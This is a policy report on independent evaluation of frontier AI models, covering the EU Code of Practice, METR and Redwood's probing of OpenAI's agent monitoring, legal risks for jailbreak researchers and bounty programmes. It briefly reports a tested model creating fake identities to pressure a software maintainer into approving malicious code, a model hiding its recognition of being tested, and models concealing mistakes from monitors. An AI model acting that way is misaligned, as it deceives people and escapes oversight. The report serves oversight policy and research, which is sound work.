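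Anthropic's reason is stronger for some of the evidence than for the rest. A description of a new training method could help a competitor. An estimate of how much all such methods had contributed would reveal much less, though it might still encourage rivals to invest in them. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

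Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. As a result, nobody outside the company learned the answer, which METR would have known if Anthropic had only redacted it.

Readers have some grounds for trusting METR. It disclosed the redactions and the cancelled check, and it had criticised Anthropic publicly in May. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed their work. But METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A second evaluator who saw the same data and reached the same conclusion would be more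 reassuring than further disclosures from METR. The AI Office could also ask Anthropic for the hidden evidence.

### Access at OpenAI and for government testers

OpenAI has also let outsiders examine its internal systems. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the software that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version that existed up to 21 July 2026. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but that METR has not verified this.

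On 16 November OpenAI announced a longer arrangement, its first embedded assessments, by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four groups will independently evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The evaluators work in a secure environment on site, and the protocols cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

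Governments have separate access to the models. OpenAI said in June that it would comply with President Trump's voluntary executive order on AI and let the US government review its models before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The UK AISI has continued to test Anthropic's models. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real person, who maintained software on the code-sharing site GitHub, into approving malicious code. The institute investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm, but the incident shows that evaluators need secure test environments to protect the public as well as the company.

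### Signatories and non-signatories

The Future of Life Institute's comparison covered four companies that had accepted the Code's Safety and Security chapter and four that had not, including the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

| Company and model | Safety chapter | Outside evaluators | Longest access before release | Deepest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Signed | UK AISI and Apollo Research | About a week for the UK AISI | Early copies of the model, through an API | After company review |
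| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Signed | Nine, all named | 2 to 3 weeks | Helpful-only version | With company approval for tests before release |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Signed | Several, unnamed | 3 to 5 weeks | Black-box, with safety filters off | Google's staff wrote up the results |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Signed | Unnamed | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not signed | A Chinese government institute | Not given | Helpful-only or base model | No approval needed after release |
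| Meta, Llama 4 | Not signed | None mentioned | | | |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not signed | None mentioned | | | |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not signed | None mentioned | | | |

All four signatories reported outside testing, but only one of the four non-signatories did. The table is less reliable than it looks because the entries for xAI and Z.ai come entirely from the companies' own survey answers. xAI reported giving its evaluators more time than any other company did, and Z.ai reported giving them the most freedom to publish. xAI did not name its evaluators, so nobody could ask them whether its answer was true. Z.ai's only named evaluator belongs to a Chinese ministry and looked at "general safety issues".

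A blank entry also doesn't prove that a company has never worked with outsiders. METR lists Meta among the companies with which it has piloted assessments of severe risks, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon. Meta and DeepSeek also published the weights of the models in the table, so outsiders could test them after release without requesting access. Testing after release can't replace testing before it, because a developer cannot recall published weights if someone finds a serious danger.

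### What companies say about complying

In July 2026, two days before enforcement of the AI Act's rules for these models began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which describes how it was meeting them. The document mentions OpenAI's Red Teaming Network of outside experts, its work with CAISI and the UK AISI, and its support for better third-party evaluation. It does not specify how long evaluators get, which versions they can use or how many have access after release. These are the main details needed to judge whether the access OpenAI gave was "adequate" under the Code.

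OpenAI's public summary of its safety framework under the Code gives more detail about risks but makes no firmer commitment to using outside evaluators. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which may include independent third-party evaluators. The word "may" could be there only to allow for the Code's exemptions from outside testing, and OpenAI may have made a firmer commitment in the full framework, which the AI Office can read. The summary also contains no criteria for evaluators who want access after a model's release, though the Code requires signatories to publish some.

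In its October announcement, Anthropic named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Google reported in its published documents and survey answers that it pays its outside evaluators and lets them choose their own methods. Its own experts then rate how serious the results are. Google's evaluators had more time than OpenAI's, but Google had more control over what readers learned from them.

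### Did signing change behaviour?

Much of this testing began before the Code existed. Google's evaluators used a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 6 May 2025, two months before the Commission published the final text. Several companies had promised outside testing in 2023. OpenAI's *A primer on the EU AI Act* presents the company's existing work, including its Red Teaming Network, as a basis for a Code built on "industry best practices".

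Companies that already allowed outside testing seem to have found the Code easier to accept. Meta is a partial exception, since it had worked with METR and still refused to sign. It may have objected to other parts of the Code, so its refusal is weak evidence about its attitude to evaluators.

The greatest changes in access came more than a year after the first signatures. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed incidents involving their models, Amodei had made his promise, and both companies had signed the White House accord. The AI Office had begun asking developers about outside evaluators in August, shortly before the two companies announced their embedded arrangements. Its questions may have encouraged these arrangements, but Anthropic's announcement cited Amodei's promise and the accord.

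There is also little sign that 20 business days of access has become normal. METR had 10 days with Mythos 5.1, after enforcement had begun. Another evaluator may have had longer, or Anthropic may have relied on one of the Code's exemptions.

The Code could still make it harder for companies to stop outside testing. OpenAI would have to answer to the AI Office if it ended such testing next year, whereas Z.ai could withdraw the access it described in the survey without breaking any promise under the Code.

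## Can researchers whom no company has selected test models and publish the results?

Independent researchers can test any model they can buy access to, but they have little legal protection, and the developer can usually close their accounts for it. Much of this work involves jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI run public programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, but both exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic has another programme that pays for some jailbreaks, but the people it admits need permission to publish them.

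Suppose a university researcher with an ordinary paid account notices that a chatbot answers dangerous questions more readily when she presents them as a translation exercise. She wants to measure how often the trick works and on which subjects, then publish a paper. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists similar studies in which outsiders found real flaws. Some got past safeguards by using less common languages, and others removed them by training models further through the companies' own interfaces.

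### What could stop her work

Her experiment probably breaks the company's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven developers' policies in early 2024 and found that the terms for popular systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many methods researchers use to find flaws, including jailbreaks. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues wrote in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

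A company may suspend a researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They describe one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Repeated suspensions without refunds can cost a user hundreds of dollars, and a company may also block the user's credit card and email address. Only three of the seven developers they reviewed appeared to have an appeals process.

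If a company suspends a researcher's account, it also interrupts any other research she does with it. She might therefore choose a milder subject than weapons, or show her results only to friends. Longpre and colleagues had seen researchers do both, but they acknowledged that their evidence came from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with such work. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said at an October 2024 workshop that real examples of abandoned research would help the case for legal protection. Campaigners probably had few such examples.

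Even if a researcher whom no company has selected keeps her account, the safeguards may spoil her measurements. When the chatbot refuses a request, she cannot tell whether the model refused, a separate filter blocked her prompt, or the website cut off the answer, so she can report only that the product as a whole refused. An external evaluator with the filters switched off could find out which it was.

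The model may also change before she finishes. Suppose her trick works in 30 of 50 attempts in March and 5 of 50 in April. The company may have fixed the flaw, added a filter that recognises her wording, or replaced the model. If it has withdrawn the March version, nobody else can repeat her first result, and a reviewer may wonder whether she made a mistake. Researchers can avoid this by studying models with published weights, which they can run on their own computers without risking a ban. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama models partly for this reason. But a flaw in Llama may not exist in the products most people use.

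A researcher whom no company has selected must pay for her own tests. To be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, she would need about 3,000 runs without seeing it. At an assumed 50 cents a run, this would cost $1,500, and she would have to pay again to test the next version.

### Legal risks in the United States

A lawsuit is less likely than a suspended account but would be much worse. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A company could try to apply either law to a jailbreak, though Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the legal analysis is complicated for attacks on AI models. Some violations of each law are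 crimes, and a company's promise not to sue would not prevent a prosecution.

Klyman and colleagues argue that these risks are real. They cite lawsuits and threats against traditional security researchers, and OpenAI's allegation that the *New York Times* hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright lawsuit. None of these is a case of an AI developer suing a safety researcher. But a university's lawyers may advise against breaking a company's terms even if nobody has yet been sued for doing so.

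The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the computer-access law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other firms, as saying that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Using a chatbot to break into someone's email account is clearly security research, but getting one to produce racist text or instructions for a poison may not be.

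Copyright law has an exemption for security research. In October 2024, in its last round of exemptions, the US Copyright Office refused to add one for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that an official said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the refusal was not a judgement on its merits. The Office called the provision "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies" (Ritti, 2024, *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Office must consult, had supported enabling the research.

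The refusal might reassure researchers slightly if it means that the Office does not see section 1201 as the obstacle to their work, but it gives them no defence if a company sues. The U.S. Copyright Office is now considering ten classes of exemption for its next round, and supporters have until 7 December 2026 to send their first comments, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. If one of the ten covers AI research, it could take effect in October 2027 and last for three years.

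### Does the EU Code protect her?

The EU Code's ban on retaliation probably does not protect her. It covers "independent external evaluators", which under Measure 3.5 seems to mean people a company has accepted for free access under its published criteria. She has not applied, and she pays for her access like any other customer.

There is a reasonable argument that the Code's protection also covers researchers the company did not select. The Code's definition of independence does not require selection, and someone who pays for her own account is arguably more independent than someone who receives free access. Several conditions of the protection, such as leaving users' data alone and following the company's published procedure for reporting flaws, would work equally well for unselected researchers. Measure 3.5 also lists work with independent researchers as one way to monitor a model after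 release, and a company that bans them for finding flaws loses useful information.

The narrow reading still seems more likely to prevail, because the wider one would extend a promise made to a limited group to every customer who calls herself a researcher. Companies would have expected the Code to state such a broad promise plainly. The AI Office could publish guidance, but until it does, a researcher whom no company has selected would be unwise to rely on the Code.

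A researcher would be safer if she applied before starting her tests, but she may have trouble finding out how. The public summary of OpenAI's framework, for example, contains no criteria for applicants.

Even under the wider reading, a researcher would have to follow the company's disclosure procedure. Under Anthropic's public bug bounty policy, dated 7 May 2026, researchers must not disclose a vulnerability until they have written confirmation from the company, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it. Anthropic may use a different procedure for evaluators under Measure 3.5, with the Code's usual limit of 30 business days, but a researcher who found only the bounty policy would not know how long she might have to wait.

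The White House accord does not help her either, because it calls only for an auditor or evaluator that the company chooses.

### The campaign for a safe harbour

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. The letter focused mainly on proprietary models, especially those with millions of users, according to the announcement on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website.

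Under the legal safe harbour, a company would publicly promise to treat good-faith research as authorised under the computer-access law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith. The company could not be the sole judge of her good faith, a role that Meta and Anthropic gave themselves in their policies at the time.

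The technical safe harbour would protect a researcher's account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise research, offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also run an access programme with independent review of proposals, and could not reject research for being against its interests.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users or looking at their data, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The EU Code's limit is normally six weeks, so researchers could disclose flaws sooner under the Code than under the campaigners' proposal.

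One objection is that a criminal could pretend to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what a person did, so someone who broke the law or the reporting rules could not claim it. This is a good answer for lawsuits, where a court can examine the evidence afterwards, but a less convincing one for account suspensions. If someone is asking detailed questions about a pathogen, the company has to decide straight away whether to cut them off, and finding out later that they had lied would not undo the harm. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked researchers who were using Claude for possible bioweapon research, as Tom's Guide reported in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. It probably could not have done so if everyone with a research job were exempt from its rules.

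Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways around this problem. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance and give them access through its own account, for which it would be responsible. The University of Michigan has already acted as such an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. But the artist whom Midjourney suspended might have struggled to find an institution to vouch for him. Alternatively, a company that did not want to share control could let researchers appeal after a suspension. Approval in advance makes more sense for work on weapons, where a mistake could do great harm, and appeals should be enough for most other subjects.

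### Reporting a flaw that several models share

After testing a model, a researcher still has to decide whom to tell. At the October 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that testers of ordinary software have settled rules for this, but his own process for AI flaws was to write a paper and post it online. When a flaw affects a model that many businesses build on, it is unclear whether the researcher should tell the developer, the businesses, or both.

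*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors for a standard report and a central office to handle it. The researcher would identify the system and the dates of her tests, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the company policy that the system's answers violated. She would also say how often the trick worked, such as 30 times in 50 attempts, because a trick that works more than half the time is more urgent than one that worked once.

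A researcher who found a flaw would report it to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass the report to everyone affected. This might include the developer, companies that host the model or build apps on it, and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay, which the centre would set if the flaw were sensitive.

The main advantage of a central office for reporting flaws is that it could co-ordinate repairs across companies, since a flaw in one model often exists in similar models. If a researcher finds a translation trick that works on three companies' chatbots and tells only one of them, the other two remain vulnerable. If she publishes as soon as the first company has fixed the flaw, she may give attackers a method that works on the others. However, the office would also hold a collection of unrepaired flaws that criminals would want to steal.

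People from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and HackerOne, wrote the proposal. Their involvement shows some interest inside the industry but did not commit their employers to anything. In April 2025 the team planned to build a prototype website for the reports and was discussing a trial of the centre with partners, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Anthropic's and OpenAI's current programmes still direct researchers to each company's own staff, though Anthropic's public policy allows them to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations.

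### What companies have adopted

Some companies responded quickly to the 2024 campaign. After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on "model issues" and, in some limited cases, to academic research on model safety. Anthropic began paying for certain jailbreaks after the paper came out. Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its interface if researchers properly disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. Klyman and colleagues considered all three exceptions in an industry that otherwise protected only security research.

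HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced in January 2026, is the nearest thing to a common standard (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else sues. This is close to the legal part of what the campaigners wanted. It is less clear whether the exemptions would keep an account open after an automated system had flagged it.

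The standard also covers only systems the company owns or controls, so if an airline adopted it for a chatbot built on another firm's model, the airline's promise would not bind the model's developer. Adopting the standard does not change which systems and flaws a company accepts reports about. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but companies must opt in to the AI version.

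Anthropic is a HackerOne customer but does not appear to have adopted the AI safe harbour by May 2026. The entry for it in the record of Anthropic's public bounty was empty. This is weak evidence, because the entry for the older security safe harbour was also empty, even though Anthropic's previous reporting programme had adopted that one.

In its policy, Anthropic promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules, but reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues had objected to that wording two years earlier. HackerOne's guidance also advises against letting the organisation decide alone, and recommends that the two sides look to common practice when they disagree.

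The policy covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Anthropic asks people who find jailbreaks to report them by email, and has a separate public form for jailbreaks that work across many questions about biological threats. The promise not to sue seems to apply only to research within the policy, so it may not protect people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic nevertheless cites its reporting channels and bounties among the ways it meets its voluntary commitments.

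### Programmes that researchers can join

The researcher could look for a programme that gives her permission in advance. The table gives the main terms of five programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI have described publicly.

| Programme | Who can join | What it covers | What it offers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public bug bounty | Most people, except those under US sanctions | Flaws in infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks | Payment and a promise not to sue | Anthropic judges good faith; no disclosure before written confirmation |
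| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Free access for testing; up to $35,000 per jailbreak | A confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone may apply | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets and ways around account controls, but not jailbreaks | Rewards | A hijack must work at least half the time |
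| OpenAI's private bounty campaigns | Applicants, when a campaign is open | Particular harms, such as biological risks in GPT-5 | Rewards | OpenAI sets the subject |
| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | Applicants whom OpenAI selects | Tests that OpenAI commissions | As little as 5 to 10 hours of work a year for some members | OpenAI decides who does each test |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* would suit her best if her trick worked on biology questions. Anthropic gives participants a set of harmful biological questions and looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions without much adjustment. Participants get a free copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with the usual safeguards switched on, so they can test whether the safeguards work but not what the model could do without them.

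In exchange, she would need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it had already fixed, or to describe the models and safeguards she had tested. She could still tell people that the programme exists and that she belongs to it. She would also have to let Anthropic use whatever she submitted to develop its models. Evaluators with access under Measure 3.5 can refuse such use.

Anthropic has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, since anyone who read about it could use it. There is also some reason to keep it secret after Anthropic has fixed it, because it may still work on other companies' models. These are reasons to delay publication longer or to remove the exact prompts from the paper. They do not justify an indefinite veto over a finding such as "the safeguards failed on eight of ten questions", which would help the public without helping an attacker much.

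The programme that OpenAI (2026) launched in March is broader than traditional security bounties and covers, for example, text on a web page that hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak the user's private information. Jailbreaks are outside its scope, although OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. The translation trick might qualify if it gave people real help with a weapon, but not if it only made the chatbot rude or got it to repeat what a search engine could easily find.

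Both companies choose whom to admit to their more sensitive programmes, and a company has little reason to admit someone it expects to embarrass it. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into its programmes. Some applicants without such contacts never received an answer. This evidence was informal, and OpenAI has added programmes since then.

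### Models that only some people can use

Testing is harder still when a company does not sell its best model to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could use its hacking ability to find and fix flaws in their own software. Independent researchers could not buy access, so they could not repeat Anthropic's tests or check its finding that the model often recognised when it was being tested without mentioning it. The selected organisations had access, but checking Anthropic's results was not their job.

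Outsiders could still examine what the company and its partners had published. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Such a review can show where a company's evidence is thin, but the reviewers cannot run the missing tests themselves.

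On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). A researcher who buys access may therefore not know what she has measured. Suppose she asks 200 difficult security questions, of which the stronger model would answer 60% correctly and the weaker one 20%. If the safeguards divert 80 of them, she can expect about 88 correct answers, or 44%. This is a fair estimate of how much the product would help an ordinary user, but it understates what the stronger model can do.

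When a company's safeguards divert some requests to a weaker model, a researcher can correct for this if the company marks that model's answers. If it doesn't, two researchers who ask slightly different questions may get very different scores even if neither makes a mistake. The problem is worst for the most dangerous subjects, since the safeguards are presumably most likely to divert questions about them.

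Governments can restrict access too. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 15 June the Trump administration had effectively barred anyone who was not a US national from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Such a ban excludes foreign members of American research teams as well as teams abroad, and even a short one can ruin a study under way.

The security case for restricting Mythos Preview was nevertheless strong. If a model is unusually good at exploiting software flaws, releasing it to everyone gives criminals the same tool as the people who repair the software. Releasing it to the defenders first gives them time to fix the flaws. Criminals could also misuse an exemption for researchers, because a company that has only an email address and a credit card number cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal.

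This case weakens as organisations fix their software and other developers catch up. Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a comparable model with extra safeguards, about two months after it restricted Mythos Preview, so the wait was fairly short. Anthropic could have made outside checks easier in the meantime by admitting a few teams specifically to repeat its main tests. It could also keep an unchanged copy of each restricted model so that researchers can check the original results once the danger has passed.

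## What safety information reaches engineers at companies that have not signed?

Engineers at companies that have not signed the EU Code mostly get what signatories publish. Signatories send the AI Office detailed accounts of which dangers they found, how they tested for them and where their safeguards fall short, but the Office must keep these confidential. A few of the largest developers also exchange information privately, and companies that build products on a signatory's model can ask the signatory questions. California requires large developers to publish safety documents whether or not they have signed a code.

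### Who receives each document

Under the terms that Samwald and colleagues drafted, a signatory sends the AI Office its full safety framework and Model Reports, along with several other documents.

| Document | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Full safety framework | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of the company approving it |
| Full Model Report | The AI Office by launch, redacted only where national security law requires it |
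| Detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards | The AI Office, on request |
| Serious incident reports | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Summaries of the framework and Model Report | The public, but only where necessary |

If the Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report at launch and the full Model Report up to 15 business days later.

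The Model Report would be useful to an engineer at another company. It includes every test result that matters for understanding the severe risks, how the company ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. It also describes the limitations of the safeguards. The chapter gives the example of a company that trains a model on examples of bad behaviour, which makes later bad behaviour harder to detect. Another developer would want to know that before training its own model.

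But the Office could not forward the whole report, because the report also contains information that no company would show a competitor, such as the techniques it plans to use over the next six months and any new architecture that makes models much cheaper to train.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a general pattern in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality, and connects this pattern with the EU's principles of transparency and proportionality. The drawback is that an engineer at a rival company counts as an ordinary member of the public, even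 though she could use the information to make her own model safer.

Article 78 still lets regulators issue warnings. If several Model Reports revealed the same danger, the AI Office could warn every developer without releasing the reports. Signatories must take account of relevant risk information that the Office sends them or publishes. The Office has no clear duty to send that information to other companies, though a public warning would reach them too.

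Measure 10.2 governs what safety information the public receives. Signatories must publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report need only include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards.

The company initially decides what is "necessary". A summary is arguably almost always necessary, because other developers can reduce a risk better if they know what went wrong elsewhere. A company could reply that the AI Office already has the full report and can act on it. The chapter does not settle the question or require a company to indicate what it has removed.

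A group of members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act alleged that the Commission had allowed elements on public transparency to be removed from the code at the last minute, Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They also complained that nobody had consulted the Parliament about the changes, although most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft.

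### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 is stricter about publication. According to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved.

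These duties apply whether or not publication is "necessary". A company may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell that something is missing and why, which is more than Measure 10.2 guarantees.

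Smaller companies that train models above the threshold publish much less. Their reports cover matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not dangerous abilities.

The most sensitive information stays confidential in California too. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office will produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.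 An engineer might learn from it that several models had evaded monitoring, but probably not how they did it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). The governor and legislature agreed amendments that bring the law into line with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and the two laws now cover the same models (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). A company can probably use much of the same material for both states. New York could add requirements later, because the amended law gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules.

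Both laws apply to Meta as much as to Google if Meta trains a large enough model. Engineers at other companies therefore get information about developers that refused to sign the EU Code as well as about signatories.

### What three engineers can obtain

Suppose a signatory discovers that its new model has learned to hide mistakes from the software that monitors it. Three engineers hear about this and want to know how the company noticed the problem and what fixed it. One works for a large developer that has not signed, such as Meta, another for a small company that publishes its models' weights, and the third builds a customer-service product on the signatory's model.

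An engineer at a large developer that has not signed can read the public summary, the documents California requires and any research the signatory publishes, but not the Model Report. Her employer may also have a private source. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Its members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta had access to this exchange even though it later refused to sign the Code.

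Outsiders cannot see what the members tell each other, so it is hard to know how useful their information sharing is. Companies will probably share news of an attacker who threatens all of them more readily than news of an embarrassing failure in their own training. Even if a signatory did report such a failure, the information might stay with a few security staff at Meta and never reach the engineer who needs it.

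The Code encourages this kind of exchange but does not require it. In its recitals, signatories recognise that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure has advantages, and that cooperation may involve agreements to share risk information while protecting sensitive details. The text does not limit such agreements to other signatories, so a signatory could make one with Meta or a start-up.

The engineer at the small open-weight developer has only the public documents. She needs the information earlier than the others because her company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. If the signatory publishes its summary a month after she releases her weights, she can use it to improve her next model but not the one already released.

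Engineers at companies that have not signed may learn little from developers of open models. The Code's documentation rules do not apply to free and open-source models that meet the Act's conditions, unless they pose systemic risk, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). The exemption saves small companies work, but they may produce fewer documents that others could learn from.

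The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) invites any current or potential future provider of a general-purpose model to sign the Code, and even a company with no plans for a systemic-risk model may sign the Safety and Security chapter. Signing would not entitle a company's engineers to read another signatory's Model Report, and engineers at Google, which has signed, have no such right either, because signatories send their reports to the AI Office and not to each other.

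An engineer building on a signatory's model can ask for more information. Under the Transparency chapter, the signatory must give companies that integrate its model the documentation intended for them. It must also answer their requests for further information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits, or to comply with the Act themselves. It must reply within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

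An engineer who uses a company's model to handle customer refunds could reasonably ask whether it is likely to hide its mistakes, since this affects whether her product works. She has a weaker claim to know how the company retrained the model to stop hiding them. That information would help her build her own model, but she hardly needs it to use this one, and the company can refuse to reveal trade secrets. xAI did not sign the Transparency chapter, so the chapter's 14-day limit for answering such requests does not bind it, but the EU AI Act still requires it to inform its customers.

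| | Engineer at a large non-signatory | Engineer at a small or open-weight developer | Engineer building on a signatory's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full frameworks and Model Reports | No | No | No |
| Public summaries and state-law documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answers about the model from its developer | Only if her company builds on it | Only if her company builds on it | Yes, normally within 14 days |
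| Private exchange through the Frontier Model Forum | If her company is a member | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Being a customer therefore makes more difference to the safety information a company's engineers receive than signing the Code does. Signing does give the company a chance to discuss the Code's meaning with the regulator.

### The Signatory Taskforce

These discussions take place in the Signatory Taskforce. According to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), the AI Office set it up on 2 February 2026 to help companies apply the Code consistently. The AI Office chairs it, and only signatories can be members. Most signatories had joined by the time of the announcement, Werner (2026) reported in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*.

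The Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members are in a public document, the Vademecum. The Office must call a meeting at least once a year and can call more, on its own initiative or when members ask. Members exchange views on how to carry out the Code's commitments, discuss new research and may comment on guidance that the Office is preparing. The Taskforce may also gather views from outsiders, so academics or engineers from other companies could contribute if asked, but that is much weaker than having a seat.

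The AI Office promised to register the Signatory Taskforce's meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. Outsiders can learn, for example, that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office explained how companies can use information about a model's real-world use to look for risks after release. It also reviewed what companies must disclose about the software that collects web pages for training. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses.

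A marginal-risk clause lets a company change its safety plans in response to a competitor's actions. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until it has strong safeguards. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, the clause could let the company release its own with weaker safeguards, on the grounds that a second such model would add little risk. This risks letting each company use the others' carelessness as an excuse. The AI Office told members they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, as CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* also reports.

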